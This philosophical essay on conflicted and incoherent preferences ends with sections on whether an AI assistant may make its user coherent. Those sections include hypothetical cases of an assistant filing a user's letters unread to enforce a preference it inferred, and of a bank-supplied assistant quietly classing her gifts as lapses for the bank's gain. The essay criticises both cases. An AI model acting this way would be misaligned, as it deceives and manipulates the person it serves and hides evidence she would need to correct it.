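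Alex Worsnip answered Kolodny in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), the book that Way reviews. Worsnip starts from the fact that people settle connected questions together. Suppose someone is considering a conference in Auckland and would have to fly there. She decides whether to attend and whether to fly at the same time, by choosing between flying to the conference and staying at home. Worsnip thinks the incoherence of intending to attend without intending to fly is a reason to leave that combination out of the options she considers. She can then compare the remaining options on their merits, without thinking about coherence. On this view, Ruth has a reason to stop judging the jobs two at a time and to consider only complete rankings of all three.

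Way suggests a simpler explanation. The traveller ignores the option of attending without flying because it is impossible, and she needs no further reason. He admits that his explanation may be hard to generalize, and Ruth's cycle seems to be a hard case, because she can choose law over the orchestra on one day and teaching over law on another. If "better than" can't go in a circle, at least one of her three preferences must be mistaken, and she has an ordinary reason to look for the mistake. But if Raz was right that neither of two careers need be better than the other, each of her preferences might be reasonable on its own, and she would have no mistake to find.

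Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a similar possibility for beliefs. Perhaps the evidence permits Ruth to be either 60% or 61% sure of rain, and so either 40% or 39% sure of no rain. If she is 61% sure of rain and 40% sure of no rain, her evidence permits each opinion, but they add up to 101%. If such cases exist, incoherence doesn't guarantee that any particular attitude is wrong. Way would say that the incoherence is a reason against holding the combination. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) takes the more modest position that coherence may matter only together with other requirements, such as responding to evidence.

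Other philosophers derive the reason from something else a person has reason to want, such as governing her own life or being intelligible to other people. Critics reply either that she could have that thing without being fully coherent, or that she doesn't always have a reason to want it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip think no proposal so far has clearly avoided both objections. Kiesewetter argues for a narrower proposal of his own, that a person who keeps an intention she won't carry out is liable to waste resources on it, as Ruth does when she pays a deposit on a flat she won't live in. That gives her a reason to stop signing leases, which she could do without ranking the careers.

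### Three ways to repair one cycle

Suppose that Worsnip is right, or that Ruth simply dislikes having circular preferences. To repair them, she has to pick which of the three preferences to reverse. The table shows how she could arrive at each new ranking by giving income, art and free time different weights and adding up each job's weighted points.

| Preference she reverses | New ranking | Weights that produce it | Totals for law, orchestra, teaching |
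|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching over law | Law, orchestra, teaching | All three count equally | 15, 14, 13 |
| Law over the orchestra | Orchestra, teaching, law | Art counts double | 16, 23, 19 |
| The orchestra over teaching | Teaching, law, orchestra | Free time counts four times | 27, 17, 28 |

Each repair leaves her equally safe from the recruiter. A rule of changing as little as possible doesn't help her choose between them, because each repair changes exactly one preference. Reversing two would give her one of the other three possible rankings. She could also withdraw all three preferences, which would leave gaps but no cycle.

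To choose among the weights, Ruth has to decide how much art and free time should count against income, which is what she was already torn about. Someone who tells her to become coherent is therefore asking her to resolve the conflict without helping her do it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that if structural rationality forbids only the combination of attitudes, then which attitude she should revise depends on her other reasons.

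A conflicted person may well have reasons to become coherent. Suppose she visits the school and learns that marking takes up most evenings, so law would leave her more free time than teaching. Since law also pays more, she now prefers it, and her preferences no longer form a cycle. But she would have had just as good a reason to visit the school if her preferences had already been coherent. She might instead give up her weakest preference, but a preference can be weak because she has hardly thought about it.

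If coherence were a reason in itself, it could also favour a job for the wrong reason. Suppose Ruth prefers the orchestra to teaching, teaching to law, and law to the orchestra, and can change only the last of these preferences. Then she can become coherent only by preferring the orchestra to law. If a reason to reach a goal is also a reason to take the only means to it, she has a reason, unrelated to music, to prefer the orchestra. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a version of this problem raised by Kieran Setiya. Some philosophers reject the principle about means. Michael Bratman, who thinks the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, replies that this reason doesn't apply when a person can't change her attitudes.

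Ruth doesn't have to repair her preferences before she can take a job, either. Levy argued that someone with cyclic preferences can choose satisfactorily from the full set of options while remaining irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip mention the idea of *rational delay*, that nobody should criticize people with limited cognitive capacities for taking some time to make their attitudes coherent. So even on a strict view, Ruth may take her month.

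### Whether people want to be corrected

A person who sees that her choices clash and wants to fix them has an obvious reason to do so. The statistician Leonard Savage found himself in this position and described it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The economist Maurice Allais had devised a problem about four gambles, which Savage laid out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
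|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes him rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because it offers five times the prize at nearly the same odds. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they give him no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4, so his two preferences conflict. Savage asked himself what he would want if he knew he held one of those eleven tickets. He decided on the $500,000, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

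Savage could have become just as consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He concluded from the table that one of his choices had to change, and his own caution about the eleven tickets determined which one. Allais thought neither choice had to change, because he held that certainty is worth something in itself, and only Gamble 1 offers it.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave people problems like Allais's along with arguments for Savage's rule, and many kept breaking it. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), such results led most researchers to conclude that people who break the rules usually mean to.

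Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, challenged that conclusion with an experiment on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. It had three stages:

1. Participants saw 18 rules, presented as pictures with coloured circles. For each one, they decided whether they wanted the rule to make a choice for them or wanted to choose for themselves. Six were standard rules of decision theory, such as transitivity. Six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". The other six were meaningless.
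2. Participants made 33 choices among gambles with prizes of up to $30, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them.
3. The researchers showed each participant the places where her choices broke a rule she had picked. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Participants picked the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%. But wanting a rule didn't help people follow it. Of those who picked transitivity, 43% later broke it. When participants saw a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

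Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They tested whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite, since someone who revises her choices to fit an absurd rule may just be trying to please the experimenter. They found a clear difference only for transitivity and for Property Alpha, the rule about menus that Mr. Polite broke with the last apple. They found no clear difference for Independence, the rule about gambles closest to the one Savage had broken. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit Independence and 31% to fit its opposite.

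Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about menus and got the same pattern, with smaller effects. They didn't repeat the test for transitivity, because so few people pick its opposite that the comparison rests on very few cases. They think people may not recognize that they have broken a more complicated rule, even when told.

These results suggest that many people in Ruth's position would want to repair the cycle once they saw it. But the participants had only a few dollars at stake and no strong attachment to any of the gambles, so they had little to lose by giving up a preference. The results also don't show that people's revised choices are closer to what they really want. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume this because people have more information when they revise. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure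 to separate preferences from mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the main experimental methods all involve some kind of "education" or "preaching". A person may therefore revise because she sees a mistake or because she has just learned what clever people are supposed to choose.

The 37% of conflicts that people left alone are also relevant to Worsnip's theory. He thinks attitudes are incoherent only if anyone who holds them and is fully aware of them all at once is disposed to revise at least one. Some participants had both the rule and their choices on the screen, and kept both. Worsnip could reply that they hadn't fully understood the rule, or that a disposition needn't show itself every time. But if Ruth sees her cycle clearly and feels no inclination to change it, he would have to say either that she doesn't have those preferences or that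 they aren't incoherent.

### Being of one mind

Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, think a divided person has reason to become more unified even if nobody could exploit her. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette and also wants not to give in, so he is conflicted but has taken a side. Frankfurt calls a person *wholehearted* if he has no reservations about the side he has taken, and *ambivalent* if he is on both sides at once. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he described ambivalence as a disease of the will, because whatever an ambivalent person does, he acts against something he endorses and so betrays himself.

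Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness is different from coherence. Ruth's preferences are coherent when she ranks the jobs by total points, but she may still be divided between them. The coffee drinker who can't taste one lump of sugar is incoherent but has no reservations about what he drinks. Ruth could become wholehearted about law and still miss the cello, as long as she no longer took that as a reason to reconsider.

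Frankfurt doesn't say which side she should take, so the problem of the three repairs arises again. He also thought people can't decide what to care about the way they decide what to have for lunch. If he was right, Ruth can't become wholehearted just by resolving to. He accepted that staying ambivalent can be sensible when a situation is unclear, but thought nobody could want to be ambivalent for its own sake.

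Christine Korsgaard asks whether a divided person acts at all. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she argues that an action must come from the person as a whole and not merely from some impulse in her. Her example is Jeremy, a student who follows every impulse and accomplishes nothing. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. On the way he sees a book he wants, but before he can buy it a friend invites him for a beer. The bar is so noisy that he gets a headache and goes home without the beer, and then his head hurts too much for him to study.

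Korsgaard thinks a person escapes this by acting on principles that she will stick to when the next impulse comes along. Like Plato, Korsgaard compares the person to a city. A city whose citizens disagree about almost everything can still act if it follows a procedure for making decisions. On this comparison, Ruth can act even if her concern for income favors one job and her concern for art favors another. She needs a way of deciding that she will stick to, such as a rule that she signs nothing until she has wanted the same thing for a month.

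This seems a better argument for unity than the money pump, because Jeremy's trouble is common and nobody caused it by trading with him. But it supports less than full coherence. Ruth's cycle among three jobs doesn't stop her from practising, paying her rent or keeping appointments, so she is already an agent. The philosopher David Enoch also asked why anyone should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense if she could be something almost the same without the required unity. A plan would have got Jeremy through his evening without changing any of his preferences.

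### Loving a parent who did harm

Suppose Ruth's father often hit her when she was a child, but also drove her to every lesson and sold his car to buy her first good cello. She loves him and hasn't forgiven him, and when she thinks about inviting him to a concert, she both wants him there and wants him to stay away. To be wholehearted about him, she would have to give up the love or the blame, or at least stop endorsing one of them. But both feelings seem to fit how he treated her.

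Several philosophers defend lasting ambivalence in cases like this. Amélie Rorty argued in "A Plea for Ambivalence" (2010) that ambivalence can be appropriate and that people sometimes do better to preserve it than to resolve it. In 2011, Patricia Marino rejected the comparison with contradictory beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but two values can both be sound even when circumstances keep a person from satisfying both. If Ruth believed both that her father hit her and that he never did, she would have to drop one of those beliefs, but she can blame him without having to give up her love for him.

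D. Justin Coates argued in 2017 that ambivalence in itself doesn't prevent someone from being an agent at her best. A person who has strong reasons on both sides but feels the pull of only one is missing something. Logi Gunnarsson's "In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation" (2014) belongs to the same debate.

Trying to get rid of one side of a conflict can also do harm. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father. The philosopher David Velleman argued that the man fell ill because he tried to shut out his hatred, and that he would have done better to accept having both feelings. Velleman thought Frankfurt's ideal came uncomfortably close to recommending that people shut out feelings in the same way.

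Frankfurt could reply that he asked for a united will, not united feelings. Ruth may love and resent her father and still be fully decided about the concert. This reply is fair, and it narrows the disagreement. Defenders of ambivalence can accept that if she invites her father, cancels, and invites him again, she hurts them both. They can say that she should decide what to do about this concert without having to settle how she feels about him.

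They haven't defended cyclic preferences, though. Ruth could coherently prefer seeing her father twice a year to never seeing him, and never seeing him to living with him. But they do give her a reason not to make her preferences coherent by ceasing to care about something that matters. If she removed her cycle among the jobs by teaching herself not to care about music, she would be coherent but would have lost something.

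### Goal conflict and well-being

Ruth might still want to resolve her conflict because it makes her unhappy. In 1988, Robert Emmons and Laura King asked students to list their *personal strivings*, the things they were typically trying to do, and to rate whether success at each would help or harm the others. Students who reported more conflict also reported more negative moods, depression and physical complaints, and had visited the health centre more often. In a second study, they sampled students' thoughts and activities at random moments. The students spent more time thinking about strivings that conflicted with their other strivings, but were less likely to act on them.

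Later research is mostly consistent with this. Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund found in 2004 that people whose goals interfered with one another had lower well-being. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal found that people with more goal conflict tended to have lower well-being and more psychological distress.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the conflict causes the unhappiness. A depressed person may see conflicts among her goals that she wouldn't see if she felt better. Hard circumstances may also cause both. For example, a single parent with two jobs may be exhausted and find that work interferes with family. Emmons and King followed their students for a year and found that earlier ratings of conflict predicted later physical complaints. The complaints are therefore less likely to have come first, but a lasting trait such as a tendency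 to worry could still explain both. To show that conflict is the cause, researchers would need the same kind of randomized trial as for incoherence.

These studies also measured conflict, not incoherence. Ruth would still report a conflict between law and music if she made her preferences coherent by ranking the jobs by total points, because success in one would harm the other. Her answer would change if the firm let her work three days a week and play music on the others, even if her preferences among the three full-time jobs still formed a cycle.

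## Whether an AI may make a person coherent

Ruth might decide not to spend another month on her conflict and leave it to an AI assistant that manages her money and calendar. The assistant would find that she wants one thing on Monday and another on Friday, and it would have to act anyway. Economists faced this problem first, when they argued about what governments and employers may do for people whose choices are inconsistent.

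### The cafeteria counter

In 2003 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued that paternalism, or steering people for their own good, is unavoidable. They gave the example of a cafeteria director whose customers choose fruit when the fruit is in front and cake when the cake is. The customers have no choice independent of the display for her to respect, so Sunstein and Thaler concluded that she should arrange the counter in whatever way would make them best off. They later called this kind of steering, which takes no option away, a *nudge*.

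The argument shows that the director has to put something at the front. She could still decide by profit, or by which cake will go stale first, so the argument also needs the premise that she ought to look after her customers. The economist Robert Sugden rejects that premise. He thinks incoherent preferences don't entitle anyone to choose between them. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, quotes his reason, which is that it benefits each person to have the chance to buy the things he wants at the moment he wants them.

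Sunstein and Thaler also wanted the director to make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by her own tastes. But the customers' judgment changes with how the counter is arranged, so she needs to know which judgment counts. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) interpret Sunstein and Thaler's answer as the choice each customer would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. They call this approach *preference purification*, because the planner treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have had without them, and acts on those.

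It is sometimes easy to tell which choice is the mistake. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a household buys from the more expensive one, it has made a mistake, because nobody prefers to pay more for the same thing. Other cases have no such standard. In a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. The way of asking seems a poor reason for more than doubling the price, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

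In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for physicians that resembles a design for an AI assistant. Suppose a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once contradicted himself in a survey about hypothetical treatments. She would fit his answers to a model that includes common biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, then set the biases to zero and choose by the preferences that remain. Those preferences would be consistent, but only because the method assumes that expected utility is the right standard and that every departure from it is a bias.

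### Whether there is anything to recover

Purification seems to picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly, so a planner who corrects for the shell should find consistent preferences underneath. Infante and colleagues say no one has shown that such an agent exists. They cite Daniel Kahneman's point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

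They test the idea on a man called Joe, who takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect intellect, memory and self-control but the same feelings. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do his health, but he may still find that this information doesn't determine how to weigh the pleasure against the health. He also still feels drawn to whichever is in front. Following that inclination breaks no rule of reasoning, so his choices can depend on which food is in front, just as Joe's do.

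A critic could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. But Joe didn't already have that ranking, and the director has no way to discover what SuperReasoner would invent.

The example assumes that reasoning leaves the value of cake and fruit open, and someone who thinks reasoning always settles such questions will reject it. Yet even the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who has defended purification, accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in a later exchange, *On the Econ within*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticized. Ruth's careers look like a clear case of what Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had in mind, because she could learn every fact about law and music and still not know how much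 income should count against art.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* appeals to structural rationality to defend purification without an inner agent. On this view, a planner asks what Ruth's preferences would be if they fitted together, and needn't claim that she secretly has those preferences. This seems to answer the psychological objection, but the planner's question has no single answer, because any of the three repairs of her cycle would make her preferences fit together.

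Oliver asks how, in practice, an outsider could tell which choice was the mistake. Many people who saved little in their thirties regret it in their seventies. Economists often blame the younger person's shortsightedness, but the older one may have forgotten what the money was for. Asking people to reflect doesn't settle it. A smoker may say that he wants to quit because he thinks the interviewer hopes to hear it, or because he overlooks the pleasure of smoking when he reflects. Oliver does accept correcting plain misunderstandings, such as when someone picks a box of bananas because she thinks it holds peaches.

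### Free to lose two pounds

If a person has no consistent preference to satisfy, a planner needs some other aim. Sugden's aim is to give people opportunities. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005) describes another Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11, with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and later sell it back for £9. Like many people, he takes more risks when he is unhappy, so he thinks the ticket is worth more than £11 when he is in a bad mood and less than £9 when he is in a good one. If he buys it in a bad mood and then cheers up, he sells it and loses £2.

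A planner could stop this by removing the chance to buy or the chance to sell. Unhappy Joe would like to stop happy Joe from selling, and happy Joe would like to stop unhappy Joe from buying. Sugden thinks Joe can still value having both options. On his account, the person who continues through time is whoever Joe is at each moment, not a judge who sides with one mood. Joe bought when he wanted to buy and sold when he wanted to sell. Although his liking for the ticket changed, he may consistently value the freedom to act on it.

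Sugden thinks markets serve conflicted people well. In an example from *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, a man plans on Friday to spend Saturday cleaning his patio, but wakes to sunshine and goes to the beach. The owner of a café there has read the forecast, expected people to change their minds, and bought extra crab. She has served a wish he did not foresee when he made his plan.

It is easy to agree with Sugden when only a crab sandwich or £2 is at stake. But he makes exceptions, and says that someone who drinks might support laws against making serious long-term decisions while drunk. The standard of opportunity is least convincing for people like that, who would, if asked, reject the choices they make in one of their moods. The standard also permits more help than it may seem to, because a friend can tell Joe that he is about to lose £2 without taking away either option.

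### What the paternalists can answer

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler have always accepted the charge of paternalism. They use people's own judgment to limit what a planner may do. His model is a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination.

His best cases don't depend on there being an inner agent. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna means to join her university's pension plan but doesn't get round to it until the university starts enrolling everyone who doesn't opt out. Ted wants to stop smoking but fails until he sees graphic pictures on the packet. All three say beforehand what they want and afterwards that they are pleased.

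Sugden doubted that many people see themselves as having Ted's problem. But when Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, 70% said yes. The question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which invites agreement, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, self-control problems seem common enough that a rule against ever steering anyone would leave many people without help they want.

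Sunstein concedes that other cases are harder. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't switch. If her employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with full cover, she would have liked that and kept it too. Thomas has an operation if his doctor stresses what he would lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is satisfied either way. Because people in these cases would approve of either nudge, their approval can't settle which one to use. It can only rule out nudges they would regret. To choose among the remaining nudges, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose for themselves.

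Sugden (2017) replied that Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* moves between two readings of "as judged by themselves" and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's answer on Thomas, that nudges don't really change preferences. On that view, the doctor has directed Thomas's attention toward one side of the matter, and Thomas's satisfaction may show only that he is still attending to that side.

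Ruth's choice of career is more like Thomas's operation than Luke's pills. Knowing what informed people usually choose wouldn't help her much either. Most law graduates with a job offer probably take it, but most of them can't earn a living by playing the cello.

### Relying only on choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) offers a planner a rule for ranking a person's options that requires no theory of mistakes. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. *Ancillary conditions* are features of the setting that may affect her choice but that the planner ignores, such as the wording, the default or the time of day. If she chooses law when the question mentions salary and music when it mentions art, the rule ranks neither above the other.

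The rule also deals with Ruth's cycle. Suppose that she takes the orchestra when all three jobs are open to her:

| Jobs available | Ruth takes |
|---|---|
| Law, orchestra | Law |
| Orchestra, teaching | Orchestra |
| Teaching, law | Teaching |
| All three | Orchestra |

She never takes teaching when she could have the orchestra, so the rule ranks the orchestra above teaching. She never takes law when she could teach, so it ranks teaching above law. But she sometimes takes law when she could have the orchestra and sometimes the reverse, so it doesn't rank those two, and the cycle is gone. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions their rule never produces a cycle. In her case, she has to take something from the full list, and the rule can't rank what she takes below anything else on it, so the three options can't form a cycle.

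The rule never overrules a choice, and the planner has "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". The drawback is that the rule often gives no answer where a person is torn. If Ruth would be willing to take any of the three jobs from the full list, the rule does not rank them.

A planner must still decide which features to ignore as part of the setting. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still matter if somebody else did the choosing. The colour of a car would, so it belongs to the car, while the day the buyer chose it is a fact about her choosing and belongs to the setting. They also let the planner discard choices that a person made while confused or manipulated. The planner must then judge error again, but it is easier to judge whether Ruth understood the offer than what she would want without any psychological influences.

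### How software imposes one ranking

A planner who purifies someone's preferences at least knows that she is doing so. A learning system can do it through an assumption that nobody stops to examine. Suppose that the assistant asks Ruth to compare each pair of jobs ten times over a few months. It gives every job a score, and assumes that the chance of her choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

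so that equal scores mean a 50% chance. It then finds the scores that make her actual answers most likely. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings commonly use a model of this kind.

| Ruth prefers | Her answers | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Law to the orchestra | 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| The orchestra to teaching | 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| Teaching to law | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 |

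Law won 13 of its 20 comparisons, the orchestra 10 and teaching 7, so their scores fall in that order. The assistant now predicts that Ruth will prefer law to teaching about 70% of the time, though she preferred teaching in six answers out of ten. It has removed the cycle in her preferences by reversing the weakest one. No one decided that this was the right repair. The designer only assumed that each job has one score, and a set of scores can't form a cycle. If her three preferences had been equally strong, all three jobs would have had the same score, and the assistant would have treated her as indifferent and easily swayed by a small bonus.

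Researchers noticed early that people aren't consistent, and tried to build the inconsistencies into their models. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman considered someone who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A system that assumes consistency would infer that he prefers doughnuts. Theirs could also infer that he prefers the café but gives in to whatever is close. Like the physician, the designer has to specify in advance what counts as a lapse.

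In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why that step can't be avoided. They treat behaviour as the result of what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. Ruth could be a perfect reasoner who wants precisely what she does, or a perfectly perverse one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here, because the absurd combinations can be about as simple as the sensible one. A system therefore needs assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and it can't get these from watching her behaviour, which gives Oliver's question about the outsider a mathematical counterpart.

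An AI can learn from preferences without fitting one score per option. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) proposes a method that keeps the pairwise preferences and looks for a mixture of options that no alternative beats on average. If three options form an even cycle, the method picks each a third of the time. That is a sensible way to vary a chatbot's answers, but Ruth probably doesn't want to choose her career at random.

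Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton make a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy its user's preferences as represented by a utility function, because a single scale leaves out values that people can't weigh against each other and loses the meaning of the values behind their choices. They also deny that a rational person or machine has to maximize expected utility. They would rather have an AI system follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that are agreed on by the people the system affects.

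For Ruth, this replaces the question of what she really wants with the question of what an assistant may do for her. We already ask that about accountants and doctors, and we don't expect them to complete their clients' preferences first. But norms for a role can be vague. "Serve the client's interests" wouldn't help the assistant unless somebody also specified what to do when her interests conflict.

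### Three policies for one conflict

The comparison below is an inference from these arguments, based on an invented case rather than an experiment. Suppose Ruth has $500 left over every month, whichever job she takes. She wants to save for a flat, and she also wants to give to a fund that pays for children's music lessons. On payday she worries about money and buys a $500 savings bond. In nine of the last 24 months, a letter from the fund then arrived, and she paid a $25 fee to cash the bond and gave the remaining $475. The fees came to $225, which helped neither Ruth nor the children.

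| Policy | What the assistant does | The fees |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a purified preference | Concludes that she really wants to save, buys the bond every payday and files the letters unread | Stop |
| Act only where all parts agree | Leaves the $500 in her current account, because one want objects to the bond and the other to the gift | Stop |
| Warn and keep track | Tells her about the fees, suggests waiting a week, then does as she asks | Stop if she takes the advice |

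The first policy treats the letters as a distortion because Ruth saved more often than she gave. But the same 24 months also fit the opposite reading, that worry distorts her choice on payday and the letters remind her of what she cares about. Worse, the assistant would hide the evidence that could correct it, since after a year without letters its records would show only steady saving. Ruth might be content, as Mary was with whichever health plan she got, but that wouldn't show that the assistant had guessed right. The policy makes sense if she has told the assistant in a calm moment to stop her from cashing bonds, because she is then in Luke's position and the assistant doesn't have to guess.

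The second policy resembles the pizza committee whose members all have vetoes. It works well for changes like moving her savings to a bond that pays the same interest without a fee. But it leaves the $500 idle. A split might satisfy both wants better, but the policy couldn't choose between saving $400 and saving $100. It also favours whatever is already in place. If her employer paid the $500 straight into a pension unless she objected, her wish to save could block any change, so the employer's default would decide where the money went.

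An assistant that waits for all of a person's wants to agree can even undo a decision she has made. Suppose Ruth thinks hard and settles on saving $300 and giving $200 every month. Her wants still disagree, so the assistant would treat the question as open. In a related proposal, Green and Hojman explain inconsistent choices as compromises among conflicting preferences and judge a person's welfare by what those preferences agree on. Bernheim and Rangel object that this measure generally differs from standard welfare analysis even when the person's choices are consistent. Their own rule is based on a person's choices, so it would respect Ruth's decision as long as she kept choosing the same amounts.

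Under the third policy, the assistant could point out on payday that waiting a week to buy the bond would cost her about 40 cents in interest, at 4% a year, but could save her a $25 fee. It could also keep a list of what she has turned down, to help her follow the rule of never taking less than she has already refused. If she passed up a 4% bond to make a gift and is now about to buy a 3% one, it would remind her of the bond she turned down.

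This policy isn't neutral either. If the assistant speaks up only when she is about to cash a bond, it favors saving, so it should give the same information on payday. A warning that gives reasons still leaves her more control than a hidden letter does. Hausman and Brynn Welch drew a similar line in 2010 between rational persuasion and using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. The assistant may also be wrong to count the $25 as a loss, since buying the bond may be worth that much to her if it lets her sleep on payday. The list will go out of date as her life changes. A person who has asked for help with self-control needs more than a reminder.

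The third policy seems the safest to start from, because Ruth can ignore a bad warning but can't easily notice that a letter never reached her. The assistant could still enforce a rule she has asked it to enforce and make changes that no part of her opposes. But to warn her, it has to keep a detailed record of when she changes her mind and what she loses by it, and the recruiter would pay well for that record.

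### Sellers that learn

Incoherent people are usually reassured that exploiters are rare, as the search by Arkes and colleagues suggested. An exploiter has always had to learn a stranger's inconsistencies, reach her at the right moments, and spend hours doing it for a few dollars. Software could reduce all three obstacles, because it can hold a separate conversation with each customer, store every answer, and time its offers.

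The evidence so far concerns persuasion more than money pumps. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donors may have had orderly preferences before and after. But a system good at raising donations could remind Ruth of the music fund in any month, and one that sells savings bonds could remind her of her rent.

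An older study comes closer to automated exploitation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained programs to steer people's choices by using a model of how people learn and choose. In one task, people repeatedly picked one of two options and sometimes got a reward. The program had to assign the same number of rewards to each option, but it still led people to favour its target option by choosing when each reward came. The study shows that a program can find regularities in people's choices that they don't notice and use them to steer those choices. It doesn't show that a program could money-pump a shopper with inconsistent preferences, because the game involved no goods to trade and no preferences to contradict.

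Such exploitation has been rare, but that is therefore only weak evidence that it will stay rare. Competition may still help, as Laibson and Yariv argued, but only if Ruth sees a rival's price. A seller that talks to her in private and chooses when to do so may be able to prevent that.

If the assistant made Ruth coherent before the sellers reached her, they could no longer lead her round a cycle. That would protect her against the recruiter's trick, but it would do very little against persuasion, for which there is better evidence. Suppose the assistant has settled her on saving everything. In March a canvasser persuades her that the children matter more, so she cashes a bond and gives. In April a bank persuades her that she was rash, and she goes back to saving until the canvasser calls again in May. Her preferences satisfy the formal rules at every moment, yet she pays $25 each time she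 cashes a bond. This is the problem of the gloomy uncle, but with two uncles who both keep trying.

A week's delay, a second quotation, or a rule that nobody may sell her anything after nine in the evening would each protect her against both kinds of seller. These protections work whether or not her preferences are coherent, and they don't require anyone to decide between the flat and the children.

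Oliver draws a similar conclusion about shops. His shopkeeper notices that customers buy more discounted biscuits when full-price packets of the same biscuits stand beside them, and she arranges the shelf accordingly. The customers made no obvious error, so they don't need correcting. Oliver objects to her deliberately altering their choices for her own gain. He would let governments regulate the worst such practices, case by case and after open debate. He gives a smaller role to teaching people about their biases, because good manipulators hide what they do. According to Oliver, Sugden would forbid deception and obstruction but allow sellers to use psychological cues. Their disagreement matters much more for a canvasser that has learned which evenings Ruth is gloomy and rings on those than for a shelf of biscuits, because the canvasser may never lie to her.

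The assistant would be better placed than anyone to exploit Ruth, because it knows when she wavers, it controls what she reads, and she trusts it. If her bank supplied the assistant for free, the bank would gain whenever the assistant classed one of her gifts as a lapse. To detect this, Ruth would have to know who paid for the assistant and be able to look up which letters it had kept from her. Asking herself whether she was happy with the result wouldn't reveal it.
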